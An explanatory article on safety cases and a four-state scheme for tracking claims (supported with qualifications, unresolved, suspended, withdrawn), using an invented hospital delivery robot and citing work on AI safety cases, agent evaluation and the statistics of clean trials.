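# Claim states in safety arguments and the operating restrictions they trigger

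## What are safety claims, defeaters and claim states?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers build it from claims, which are statements about the system such as "this robot stops before touching a person". A regulator or manager relies on the safety case when deciding whether the system may run. Some assurance methods also give each claim a state, which records the claim's status at a given time. For example, a claim that had good evidence in spring may no longer be well supported by autumn because the supplier changed the software. If someone keeps the state up to date, the people in charge can see this change and restrict what the system does until someone has reviewed the claim.

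The UK nuclear industry took up safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe how other British industries followed after their own accidents: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company, which knows its own system best, has to argue that it meets the goal, whereas an older style of regulation gave the company a list of requirements to comply with.

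Standards for railways, nuclear installations, civil aviation and military aircraft also require safety cases. Cârlan et al. note that these standards require the case to reflect the system's current status, since a small change to one design document or hazard list can affect a large part of the argument.

Developers of the most capable AI models have borrowed the idea more recently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that much of this newer work covers only deployment, whereas in the older industries a safety case runs from the start of development to decommissioning. This matters for claim states because a state that can change is useful only to people who maintain the safety case after launch.

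Critics point out that nobody has produced robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them on face validity. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan highlighted the danger that a safety case can become mere paperwork. Claim states carry the same risk, because marking a claim "suspended" does not stop a robot from driving if nobody acts on the entry.

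### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result or a set of operating data, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Large claims break down into smaller ones, and evidence directly supports the smallest ones.

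Take an invented example. A robot carries medicines in blocks A and B of a hospital, running software version 4.2 and moving at up to 1.0 m/s. The top claim of its safety case, T, is that the robot is acceptably safe to deliver in A and B without an escort. T rests on three claims:

- C1: the robot stops before touching a person who crosses its path.
- C2: a remote operator can halt it within 5 seconds.
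- C3: it parks clear of fire doors when an alarm sounds.

The evidence for C1 might be a log of tests in which engineers pushed a dummy into the robot's path. For C2 it might be a set of timed halts over the hospital's wireless network, and for C3 the record of a fire drill. Each piece of evidence needs an argument connecting it to its claim, for instance that a dummy in a test corridor is a fair stand-in for a patient in block A. Inferring T from C1, C2 and C3 also needs an argument, namely that collisions, loss of control and blocked exits are the dangers that matter in this hospital. This second argument is easy to overlook. If the robot could also tip over on a ramp, T might be false even if C1, C2 and C3 were all true.

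T needs all three because none of them can replace another. At full speed the robot covers 5 metres in the 5 seconds that C2 allows the operator, so a person who steps out one metre ahead of it depends entirely on C1.

The claims as worded above are also incomplete. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, gives a stricter definition, in which a claim limits both the value of a property and the uncertainty about that value, for a certain duration and under stated conditions. Written out in full, C1 would name software 4.2, the floors of A and B, the top speed, an acceptable failure rate and an end date.

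A worked safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) comes close to that standard. Its top claim is that the probability of one company's coding agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. The claim includes a number and a time limit, and it names the agent it covers, including any updates in those months. However, the evidence for the claim is not yet in place. According to the accompanying text, the case does not argue that the agent is currently safe to deploy, only that someone could argue this once the controls are in place and the evidence has met its objectives. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls such claims aspirational. The group considers them a normal part of work in progress but recommends critical review so that they do not become self-fulfilling prophecies.

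Installing a safety feature does not by itself make a claim about it supported. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot with an onboard laser-based obstacle stop, a function close to C1. The engineers run it as an extra but keep it outside the certified safety argument, because they have not established its ratings on the standard reliability measures or whether it is independent of the rest of the robot. Their argument relies on the layout of the workspace and on a light curtain around the work area, which stops the robot when a person breaks the beam.

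### Defeaters and invalidating changes

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step from evidence to claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case contains the claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater, introduced by "unless", is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. For the hospital robot, a defeater of C1 might be that the engineers ran every stopping test on a dry floor, but the cleaners in block B mop during delivery hours.

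After a defeater is raised, engineers may be able to answer it, for instance by testing on a wet floor and finding that the robot stops in time. But they can do this only if somebody recorded the doubt properly, and Gohar and colleagues found that documentation was the weak point. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater, including the system version in which it surfaced, the events that should prompt another look at it, and whether anyone has resolved it. They have tried their format on two case studies and leave broader testing to later work.

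An invalidating change is a change to the system or its surroundings that removes the reason for relying on earlier evidence. For example, if the supplier replaces software 4.2 with a version that detects obstacles in a new way, the old stopping tests were done on software the robot no longer runs. Those tests may have been good evidence until the update, whereas the wet floor was a gap in the evidence from the first day, whether or not anyone had noticed it.

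AI systems make such changes harder to control. Lee and colleagues observe that many applications depend on a large language model maintained by another company, which may update the model without the system owner having any say. The owner then cannot freeze the configuration that the safety case describes, although older engineering practice assumed that this was possible.

A change can undermine some claims without invalidating the whole safety case. For example, a new braking motor affects C1, but a new battery supplier probably doesn't affect C3. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* says that the right response lies somewhere between doing nothing and revising everything, and that the people responsible should state and justify where their response falls in that range. To do so, they must be able to see what each claim depends on, which is often hard when the safety argument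 is written as continuous prose.

### Operating domain and operating restriction

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions it is designed and approved to operate in. For the robot, this is the corridors of blocks A and B at speeds up to 1.0 m/s.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the top of the safety case into two claims because machines sometimes leave their defined operating context. One claim covers safe operation inside that context, and the other covers what happens outside it. A departure may be planned, as when a human driver takes over, or unplanned. If a lift lets the robot out in block C by mistake, the hospital cannot rely on C1 as it stands, because nobody tested the robot there. It needs another reason to believe that the robot will behave safely until a porter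 fetches it.

An operating restriction is a limit on where, when, how fast, on what tasks or under what supervision a system may run. The hospital might let the robot deliver only in block A, at half speed, with a porter walking beside it. The original design and approval set the operating domain, and a restriction usually narrows it temporarily because the evidence has fallen short. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for turning evidence about AI systems into decisions on whether they may run. Its "Restrict" decision similarly lets a system operate only within explicit bounds on scope, exposure, duration and population while the evidence is incomplete. R-BED is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who states that nobody has validated it empirically.

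Srivastava warns that "every intervention is a new claim", and this applies to every restriction. Once a porter walks beside the robot, the hospital no longer needs T, which is about delivering without an escort. It needs a weaker claim, that the robot is acceptably safe with an escort. This claim needs evidence too, including evidence that a porter can stop the robot.

### The four claim states

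A claim can be in one of four states while a system is in service. The right-hand column gives one way C1 could reach each state.

| State | Meaning | C1, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported with qualifications | The evidence is adequate, but only for stated versions, conditions and dates. | The robot passed its stopping tests with software 4.2 on the floors of A and B. |
| Unresolved | The evidence has not been enough to support the claim or to reject it. | The engineers have tested with a standing dummy but not yet with a wheelchair. |
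| Suspended pending re-review | The claim had support, but something it depended on has changed or come into doubt, and nobody has yet checked whether it still holds. | The supplier installed new software last night. |
| Withdrawn | The hospital no longer makes the claim, because evidence showed it false or because the hospital abandoned its basis. The record stays on file. | In a repeat test the robot ran into the dummy. |

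These names are not standard terms, and published schemes divide claim states differently. R-BED has "Supported (bounded)", "Refuted", "Unresolved" and "Not applicable". It has no separate state for suspended claims. When a change makes the evidence for a claim invalid, the claim goes back to "Unresolved", which doesn't show whether it has ever had adequate support. An operator would want to know this, because a claim that was supported for two years until last night's update calls for a different next step from one that the engineers have never managed to establish.

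A claim's state describes the evidence, so a claim can be true or false in any state. For example, the robot may still stop correctly under the new software while C1 is suspended. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction using a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20. That figure measures how reliable the forecasting is, not what the weather will be tomorrow.

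The scheme is conservative, so doubt lowers a claim's standing by default. When a credible defeater appears, or something the evidence depends on changes, the claim leaves the supported state before anyone investigates or proves the doubt right. To return, it needs a re-review, in which an authorized person decides whether the evidence supports the claim again.

Industrial machines are already designed to stop more easily than they restart. The robot in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* stops whenever someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency button, and it stands still if it loses its communication link. It may not move again until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged the stop at the control panel.

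Srivastava applies a similar default to records. If an evidence record does not list the components it depends on, nobody can show that a change has left it unaffected, so any change larger than a patch requires a retest. Under R-BED, evidence awaiting a retest can keep supporting an existing authorisation until a stated deadline, but not an increase in the system's authority. A strictly conservative rule would instead suspend the claim as soon as its evidence needed retesting.

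Even the best of the four states has "with qualifications" in its name, because engineers gather evidence on a particular version, in particular places, over particular days. With C1 in that state, the hospital may rely on the robot to stop for people in blocks A and B, at up to 1.0 m/s, under software 4.2, until the date on the record. The evidence does not cover block C or a speed of 1.2 m/s.

A conservative scheme can suspend a claim that is still true, and nurses may then spend three days carrying medicines by hand while a reviewer confirms it. Such mistakes are tolerated so that the robot less often drives unescorted on a claim that has stopped being true without anyone noticing.

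## Why is a pass or fail verdict not enough?

If the hospital marked each claim as a pass or a fail instead of using four states, it would lose information about what was tested and why a claim failed. Most testing uses pass or fail, and a busy manager can read the result at a glance, but a "pass" beside C1 doesn't show whether anybody tested that the robot stops for people, which corridors and software the test covered, or how long the hospital may rely on the result. A "fail" could mean that the robot hit the dummy or that the engineers lost the recording of the trial.

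### What a single verdict leaves out

A claim can pass because nothing has contradicted it. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from automated tests of phones and payment terminals at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. In one test, the final screenshot should have contained a QR code. The test software checked only that it had taken a screenshot, and the record showed a pass. The screenshot showed the terminal's menu and no QR code. The record also had a flag for human review, but anyone who read only the word "pass" would have concluded that the display worked.

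In another test, a mechanical arm brought a phone close to a terminal, after which the phone should have opened a page in an app. The test software judged the phone by a picture of the terminal, so its verdicts were unrelated to what the phone displayed. The check passed in one group of devices where the phone was still showing its home screen, and failed in another where the phone showed a relevant page. Liu and colleagues conclude that testers should decide whether a piece of evidence can be used to support a claim before asking whether it shows the claim to be true.

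A verdict also depends on which claim the tester is checking. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) ran AI agents 192 times on a public benchmark in which they handle requests from a shop's customers. The agents returned the right goods in the right way in 187 runs, but the benchmark's grading, which covers the customer's whole request, counted only 177 successes. In one of the ten disputed runs, the agent returned a thermostat correctly but forgot to change a separate order for a mouse. It is correct to pass that run on the return and fail it on the whole request, so a bare "pass" or "fail" would mislead anyone who had the other claim in mind.

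Finally, a verdict has no end date. Gao made 48 altered copies of evidence records, some of which no longer matched the test specification. A check that only looked for damaged files accepted 36 of them. A fuller check, which also compared each record with the test it was meant to describe, rejected all 48. The agents' past behaviour had not changed, only the right to rely on the record. The log of C1's stopping tests could likewise be undamaged but out of date. Srivastava would have the hospital store the tested configuration with each piece of evidence, along with a review date and, if needed, a date after which nobody may rely on the evidence.

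### How many clean trials does a claim need?

Even a well-run test with no failures can leave a claim unsupported. Suppose the hospital will accept C1 only if the robot fails to stop in at most 1 in 100 crossings. (A real hospital would want a much stricter limit, but this one keeps the numbers small.) The engineers run 200 trials and the robot stops every time, so they mark C1 as a pass on a pass or fail sheet.

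If a robot fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A robot that fails 1 crossing in 100 has about a 13% chance of completing 200 crossings without a failure, and one that fails twice as often still has a chance of almost 2%. A perfect record over 200 crossings is therefore some evidence against these failure rates, but it does not rule them out with much confidence.

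To find out which failure rates the engineers can exclude at confidence c, set the chance of a clean run equal to 1 − c and solve for p:

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

With c = 0.95 and n = 200, the result is about 0.015. If the true failure rate were any higher, a run of 200 with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The engineers cannot exclude a rate of 0.012, at which C1 would be false, so the claim is unresolved even though they have seen no failures.

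| Clean trials, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate at 95% confidence | C1, with a limit of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | just under 0.10 | Unresolved |
| 200 | about 0.015 | Unresolved |
| 299 | just under 0.01 | Limit met |
| 2,995 | just under 0.001 | Limit met |

The bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials. At two minutes per crossing, 2,995 trials would take the engineers about 100 hours, and a single software change could force them to start again.

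Srivastava requires the limit to be fixed before the test. Otherwise, someone who had already seen the results could choose a limit to fit the results. Here, the same 200 trials would support C1 if the limit were 1 in 50.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that they come from the conditions the robot will meet in service. Suppose the engineers have only 20 different scenarios and replay each one ten times. If the robot reacts identically to each replay, they have effectively run 20 trials, and the bound is about 0.14 instead of 0.015. Gao similarly warns that, in tests of AI agents, repeats and rewordings of one task do not count as new tasks. If every trial used a standing dummy, no number of trials would show what happens when a wheelchair crosses.

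The bound is also easy to misread as an estimate. A robot with a bound of 0.015 may fail in fewer than 1.5% of crossings, or even in none, and the engineers may just not have run enough trials to show that its failure rate is below the limit.

### Pass rates with unresolved outcomes

Individual trials can also be unresolved. Gao also ran AI agents on 32 simulated business tasks, of which 30 ran to completion. The agent met all its obligations in 23 of those and violated one obligation in each of two others. The remaining five stayed open because the agent had asked for clarification and received no trusted answer, so nobody could determine which document it should have produced.

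Gao reports the pass rate as an interval when some cases are still open. The lower end is the pass rate if every open case fails, and the upper end is the pass rate if every open case passes. For n₊ passes, n₋ failures and n? open cases, totaling N, the interval runs from n₊/N to (n₊ + n?)/N. With 23 passes, 2 failures and 5 open cases, it runs from 23/30 to 28/30, or 76.7% to 93.3%.

A single pass rate would hide the open cases. A simpler check, which looked only at whether the agent had produced the right document, counted all five open cases as failures and gave 23 passes and 7 failures. Leaving them out gives 23 passes out of 25, or 92%, which looks like a good result from a slightly smaller test.

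Gao's interval looks like a confidence interval but measures something different. A confidence interval describes how far the rate in a sample may lie from the long-run rate, and it narrows as the sample grows. Gao's interval reflects only the open cases among these 30 runs. It would be just as wide with 3,000 runs in the same proportions, and it narrows only when somebody settles an open case. It doesn't include sampling uncertainty. If all 30 runs had been clean passes, Gao's interval would have shrunk to the single value 100%, but the formula for clean trials would still have given an upper limit of 9.5% for the failure rate.

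The interval cannot always be read as a bound on the true pass rate of those runs either. It can be read that way only if every open case has a right answer that nobody has yet found and every settled case is labeled correctly. The five runs without clarification do not meet the first condition, because the missing reply was part of what defined success.

When Gao hid the evidence for half of the 192 shop runs, the interval for the success rate was 47.9% to 97.9%, which contained the true rate of 97.4%. When Gao hid the necessary evidence for all 192 runs, a basic checker marked every run as a failure, although 187 had succeeded. A checker that first tested whether the evidence was complete marked every run as unknown.

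### Two studies that record the judgments separately

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a preprint by Tan (2026), divides the structural analysis of an aluminium wing spar, the beam that carries the load along a wing, into 17 units of work. An AI model wrote the program that defined the spar's shape, established software did the calculations, and an engineer made the judgements. Before the run, Tan checked that each unit had what it depended on, such as evidence that a tool suited its task or a named person with authority to decide. All 17 records were marked "ready". After the run, 12 units had passed, three needed an engineer's judgement, two had no applicable outcome, and none had failed.

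The difference between "ready" and "passed" matters most in the stress calculation. Engineers compute stress by dividing a part into a mesh of small elements, and the result should change less as the mesh gets finer. Tan's rule, fixed in advance, required the stress to be below its limit and to change by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes. The highest stress counted for the spar's flange was 246.5 megapascals on the fine mesh, 53% of the level at which the metal yields. But it had been 182.6 on the medium mesh, a change far outside the tolerance. The stress might have kept rising with a finer mesh, and the evaluation software returned "not converged" for all four stress criteria.

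Both a pass and a fail would have been wrong. A pass would have implied that the figure of 246.5 had settled, and a fail would have suggested that the spar was too weak, which nobody had shown. The buckling resistance did settle, at more than three times the required value, and the same software passed it.

Tan's rule allowed for misleading stress peaks where the spar is clamped, but not at the tip, where the load enters. When Tan later left out both ends, the flange stress hardly changed between the two meshes. That made a harmless explanation more likely for the flange, but Tan let the verdict stand because the rule had been set beforehand. The study is limited because it was a single run and Tan designed the method, approved the criteria and judged the results.

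Liu and colleagues' field trial covered 80 claims about phones and payment terminals. It labelled failures separately from runs that a device had blocked and from uncertain evidence. The reviewers labelled 27 claims as passed, 2 as failed, 44 as blocked and 7 as uncertain. With only pass and fail labels, the 51 blocked and uncertain claims would have to be counted as failures, which gives a pass rate of 34%, or dropped, which gives 93%. The developers would learn very little from either figure, since their main problem was devices blocking runs.

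The automatic checker found all 27 genuine passes but also wrongly passed three claims that the reviewers had labelled as blocked, though one of those labels is open to dispute. Liu and colleagues had planned to compare the checker with an AI model that judged the same evidence, but they mistakenly withheld the full rules from the model. When they supplied the rules afterwards, the model wrongly passed only two claims, so the trial doesn't show that their particular checker is needed. Separate labels proved workable in the trial, but a checker can still pass a blocked run even when it has a label for blocked runs.

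A controlled experiment gives better support for matching evidence to claims before judging the claims. Liu and colleagues generated 2,304 claims about payments in which different transactions reused the same identifiers. An AI model that had to match the records and judge the claims together passed 160 of the 1,532 claims that should not have passed. When the researchers gave it the correct matches, it passed five. The data were synthetic, and with real records, the matching rule itself could also be wrong.

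Liu and colleagues also point out that "never returning PASS is trivially safe", so they report how many genuine passes a checker finds as well as how many false ones. Claim states need the same test, because a hospital that marked every claim unresolved would never rely on a false one but would never use its robot either.

### A number instead of a state

The hospital could replace the pass or fail verdict with a number instead of a set of states. It could record, for example, that it is 97% confident in C1 and lower the figure when doubts arise. A number can express small differences in confidence and help engineers decide where more work would do the most good.

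*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes how to calculate confidence in a top claim. The calculation starts with people's confidence in each piece of evidence and combines these figures step by step up to the top claim. One way is to multiply them. A more cautious way is to add up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence, and subtract the total from 1. The hospital's claim T rests on four things: C1, C2, C3 and the argument that these three cover the dangers that matter. With 0.99 confidence in each, both methods give 0.96 for T. With 0.90 in each, the first method gives 0.66 and the second gives 0.60.

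These losses accumulate quickly in a large safety case. If each of the four parts rests on four parts of its own, and so on down, multiplying their confidences gives 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two, 0.52 after three and 0.07 after four. At four levels the top claim depends on 256 items, each 99% certain, and adding their doubts instead gives a confidence of zero.

Barrett and colleagues met the same problem in a small part of a safety case arguing that an AI model could not give attackers meaningful help with cyberattacks. Even with only seven components, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the result. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures, especially for judgements about future events, though they note that several independent arguments for the same claim might help.

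Bloomfield and Rushby consider the calculated totals too pessimistic, because aircraft with very large safety cases have good safety records. They use the numbers mainly to compare parts of a case and to find weak spots.

Bloomfield and Rushby also calculate a number only after people have judged that the argument is sound, meaning that every step follows and every piece of evidence is strong enough. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published ways of calculating confidence and found, by altering the inventors' own examples, that all 12 could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods tried to use probability where logic was needed. In the hospital example, high confidence in C1, C2 and C3 would produce a high figure for T even if nobody had thought about the ramp.

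The starting figures are also a problem because they come from human judgement and vary from person to person. Barrett and colleagues propose replacing the human panel with several AI models that exchange estimates, which would make the procedure easier to repeat. However, Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, so the models on such a panel may agree because they share a mistake.

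Engineers can combine numbers with test results, which they cannot do with states. In Bloomfield and Rushby's simplified formula, the chance of a critical failure is the chance that the system contains a fault multiplied by the chance that a faulty system fails. If a sound safety case justifies 90% confidence that there is no fault, testing only has to show that a faulty system would fail less than once in 100 demands to bring the overall chance below 1 in 1,000. By the trial counts above, that takes 299 clean trials instead of 2,995. The saving depends entirely on the 90% figure, which Bloomfield and Rushby expect people to reach by overall judgement because the step-by-step calculation will often give a lower one.

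A confidence figure of 60% for C1 does not show whether the claim is unresolved or suspended, so the engineers who run the robot day to day cannot tell from it what to do next.

A number is easier to justify when it is part of the claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that an AI system poses no cyber risk, which is very hard to support, with the claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is below a stated figure. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting a reliability figure in the claim when the claim is about reliability. C1 already includes a limit of 1 in 100, and its state records whether the evidence meets that limit.

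### Two objections

One objection to reporting more than a pass or fail verdict is that the decision to switch on the robot is itself yes or no, so the evidence might as well be reported that way too.

But the hospital may have to decide whether to run the robot in block A at half speed with a porter, in block A alone, or in both blocks at full speed. The same evidence for C1 can justify approving one of these and refusing another, and a single verdict on C1 cannot show which. Srivastava therefore keeps the test result, the assessment of the claim and the decision to operate as three separate records. A manager can still make an exception and run the system while a claim is unresolved, but has to record a reason, an approver and an end date, and the claim stays unresolved. With a single verdict, a manager who wants the robot running has a reason to change the fail to a pass, and the next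 shift will then believe that the robot passed its tests.

The objection has some force. If the hospital stops the robot in every state but the best one, the differences among the other three don't affect what the robot does at seven in the morning. Those differences still help the engineers decide what to do next, but the hospital gains flexibility only if it has rules for what the robot may do in each state.

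The other objection is that extra states let an organisation hide a failure. Suppose the robot brushes the dummy in trial 140. A manager under pressure might call the trial disturbed and leave C1 marked unresolved for a year, whereas on a pass or fail sheet they would have had to write "fail".

A manager can also hide a failure on a sheet that allows only "pass" or "fail" by writing "pass", as the missing QR code shows. The hospital can make it harder to hide failures under "unresolved". It can define in advance what counts as a failed trial and what counts as a disturbed one. It can keep every open trial in the total, as Gao does, so that disturbed trials reduce the lower end of the pass rate instead of being left out. It can also refuse to treat an unresolved claim as permission to operate, which removes most of the incentive to record a failure as unresolved.

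None of this stops a manager from deliberately mislabelling a trial. Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. The experiments by Gao, Tan and Liu and colleagues don't resolve either problem, since they examined labels and evidence, not organisations with a schedule to meet. Someone outside the team that wants the robot running would need to check why, and for how long, a claim has been unresolved.

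## What puts a claim into each of the four states?

To use claim states, the hospital needs a register with one entry per claim and rules for changing it. Each entry records the claim's current state, the date, the reason, and the person or automatic check that assigned the state. The four state names are working definitions, since no published framework appears to use them together, but many of the rules behind them come from published proposals, mostly 2026 preprints.

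### Unresolved

Every new claim starts as unresolved. Whoever writes the claim can enter it without approval, because the hospital can't rely on an unresolved claim. It stays unresolved while there are too few tests, the tests leave out conditions the claim covers, or the results don't settle the question, as with the stress figures for Tan's wing spar.

The entry must contain the claim's full wording, the limit it has to meet, the evidence so far and the evidence still missing. It should describe the missing evidence specifically enough that engineers know what to do next, for example "no trials yet with wheelchairs" rather than "needs more testing".

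Srivastava gives an invented example of an AI agent that handles refunds. The claim is that a check on the company's server blocks refunds above a limit, and the company tolerates a failure rate of at most 10%. In 25 forced attempts, no such refund gets through, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved. The company then adds an independent authorisation service, and a reviewer from outside the team forces 60 attempts. Again none gets through, the bound falls to 6.0%, and the claim becomes supported for that version and that period.

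### Supported with qualifications

A claim enters this state when the evidence meets a limit fixed before the tests and every credible defeater has been answered. Only an authorised reviewer may assign the state, and the reviewer should not be the person who made the claim. *Assay* (2026), a proposal for tracking claims about software written with AI help, likewise lets anyone make a claim but bars them from ruling on it.

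A claim's state also depends on how independent its evidence is. Srivastava grades independence from I0 to I3. At I0, the team that builds or runs the system assesses itself. At I1, the assessor is a separate team under the same management; at I2, an independent department with its own reporting line; and at I3, an outside party with no commercial dependence on the result. When a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, R-BED does not allow I0 evidence alone. A robot that hits a frail patient could cause such harm, so the supplier's own stopping tests would not be enough for C1.

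The entry must also state the qualifications in terms that somebody who never saw the tests can check. A porter should be able to look at the robot, the corridor and the calendar and tell whether the claim covers the next delivery. The table shows how the qualifications for C1 might read if the tests eventually support it.

| Qualification | Too vague to check | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Current software | Software 4.2 with the original braking motor |
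| Place | Normal hospital corridors | Corridors of A and B, dry floors, up to 1.0 m/s |
| Population | Patients and staff | Adults on foot and adults in wheelchairs |
| Dates | Recently tested | Tests run 5–16 October 2026; valid until 31 March 2027 |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a longer list for robots and similar systems, including the tools the system uses, who has authority over it and what level of risk is acceptable. The paper also recommends stating which changes or observations should lead to a restriction or fresh validation. Without that statement, the only person who knew that C1 depended on the braking motor may be a reviewer who has since left the hospital.

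A qualification can be checkable and still be useless. If the engineers never test with wheelchairs, they could limit C1 to people on foot, which would accurately reflect their tests. But the robot can't control who crosses its path, so C1 would be useful only in corridors where the hospital can keep wheelchairs out.

Engineers can also write a claim broadly enough that it will still apply after changes. For example, the claim about a coding agent in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* extends to future updates. But the evidence then has to cover updates nobody has written yet, which is much harder than testing one version.

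### Suspended pending re-review

A claim can be suspended only if a reviewer once accepted it. It is suspended when something it depended on changes, when a credible doubt appears or when its end date passes. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes operating certificates for high-risk AI systems, lists four grounds for suspending or revoking a certificate: a serious incident, evidence that turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, a change beyond the approved scope, and a new threshold from the regulator. These grounds were proposed for permissions to operate, but they also make sense for claims. The last is easy to overlook because the robot has not changed. If the hospital lowered the acceptable failure rate for C1 from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a test that met the old limit might fall far short of the new one.

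Anyone who works with the robot may suspend a claim. An automatic rule may also suspend one, such as a rule that compares the installed software with the version in the register. The entry must give the change or doubt, the evidence it affects, the last date the claim had support, the name of the person who must re-review the claim, and the deadline for that review.

The hospital can tell a suspended claim from an unresolved one by checking whether an authorised reviewer ever accepted it. If one did, the claim is suspended, and the engineers have a test method that worked and know what has changed since, so they may only have to repeat some of the tests. For an unresolved claim, they may not have a suitable test. A suspended claim is still no safer to rely on in the meantime than an unresolved one.

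Suspension does not mean that the robot failed. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for checking that AI agents have completed their tasks, treats its certificates similarly. An invalidated certificate stays on file as a record of past success but no longer counts as support, and its invalidation does not count as a failed attempt.

*Assay* marks outdated claims as "stale" separately from their state, so a claim can be both "accepted" and "stale". A stale claim cannot be accepted again until someone makes a new attestation. This preserves the claim's history, but a hurried reader may see "accepted" and miss the "stale" mark. Making "suspended" its own state avoids this problem because the reader has only one label to check.

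The re-review may restore the claim, perhaps with narrower qualifications, or lead to its withdrawal. If the result is inconclusive, the claim remains suspended until the deadline, because nobody has yet established whether it holds. After the deadline, the hospital withdraws the claim and, if it still wants to make it, opens a new one as unresolved. The deadline prevents a claim from staying suspended for years while everyone assumes somebody else is working on it.

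### Withdrawn

The hospital withdraws a claim when evidence shows it is false or when the hospital abandons the basis for it, for example because a test log turns out to come from a different robot. The claim's owner or an authorised reviewer makes the decision and records the reason, the evidence and any claim that replaces the old one.

The wording of C1 determines whether one collision refutes it. "The robot stops before touching a person" allows no exceptions, so one collision with the dummy refutes it. If C1 instead allows up to 1 failure in 100, one collision in 200 crossings does not refute it. A robot that fails at exactly that rate would have five or more collisions about 5.2% of the time, and six or more about 1.6% of the time. The engineers would therefore need six collisions to say with 95% confidence that the robot exceeds the limit.

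One collision is a credible defeater, so if C1 had been supported, it is suspended immediately, and the hospital should not wait for six collisions. The engineers might then find that the robot always fails to detect people who come from behind a particular kind of trolley. If such trolleys are common in A and B, that finding shows that C1 is false, even though the robot has hit the dummy only once.

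Suspended and withdrawn claims both lack current support, but only a suspended claim has an open question and a person who has to answer it. A claim can be withdrawn without being false, so the reason in its entry matters as much as its state. For example, if the hospital decides to send a porter with every delivery, it can withdraw T, which is about delivering without an escort, even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

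The entry stays in the register because people relied on the claim while it stood. If a patient reports in November that the robot bumped into her in June, an investigator needs to know what the hospital believed in June and on what evidence. Gao applies a similar rule to test cases for AI agents. Withdrawing a case prevents further use, but the earlier evidence and the records of past use remain.

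Keeping the entry also makes it harder to bring back a bad claim under a new name. Otherwise, an engineer who joins next year could propose C1 again in good faith, repeat the trials that went well and never learn about the trolley. In *Assay*, refuted and superseded claims cannot change state again. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026), a design for an organisation's shared knowledge base, is slightly more lenient. A claim that the system retracted for lack of support returns to "proposed" if the support comes back, but after that only a person can accept it. If a person rejected the claim, new support does not reopen it. The stricter rule is simpler for the hospital's safety claims. Under it, anyone who wants to revive C1 has to open a new claim that refers to the old one.

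### Which transitions are permitted?

| From | To | Who may make the change | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claim | Unresolved | Anyone who writes a claim | Full wording and a limit |
| Unresolved | Supported with qualifications | Authorised reviewer | Evidence that meets the limit and no unanswered credible defeater |
| Unresolved | Withdrawn | Claim's owner or authorised reviewer | Evidence that the claim is false, or a decision to give it up |
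| Supported with qualifications | Suspended | Anyone, or an automatic rule | A stated change or doubt, or a passed end date |
| Supported with qualifications | Withdrawn | Claim's owner or authorised reviewer | Evidence that the claim is false, or an abandoned basis |
| Suspended | Supported with qualifications | Authorised reviewer | A re-review with evidence for the system as it now is |
| Suspended | Withdrawn | Claim's owner, authorised reviewer, or an automatic rule at the deadline | Evidence that the claim is false, an abandoned basis, or no answer in time |
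| Withdrawn | None | Nobody | A new claim, which starts as unresolved |

An unresolved claim cannot become suspended, because it has no support to suspend. If someone raises a doubt about it, the doubt goes into the claim's entry as one more thing to settle. A supported claim cannot become unresolved either, since that would hide its history.

A claim's qualifications can change while its state stays the same. Extending C1 from blocks A and B to block C means relying on the robot in a new place, so it requires evidence and a reviewer, just as a first acceptance does.

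### Why is it easier to lower a state than to raise it?

A cleaner who sees the robot slide on a wet floor can suspend C1 without proving anything, because the hospital loses only some deliveries if the suspension was needless, while restoring C1 by mistake could injure someone.

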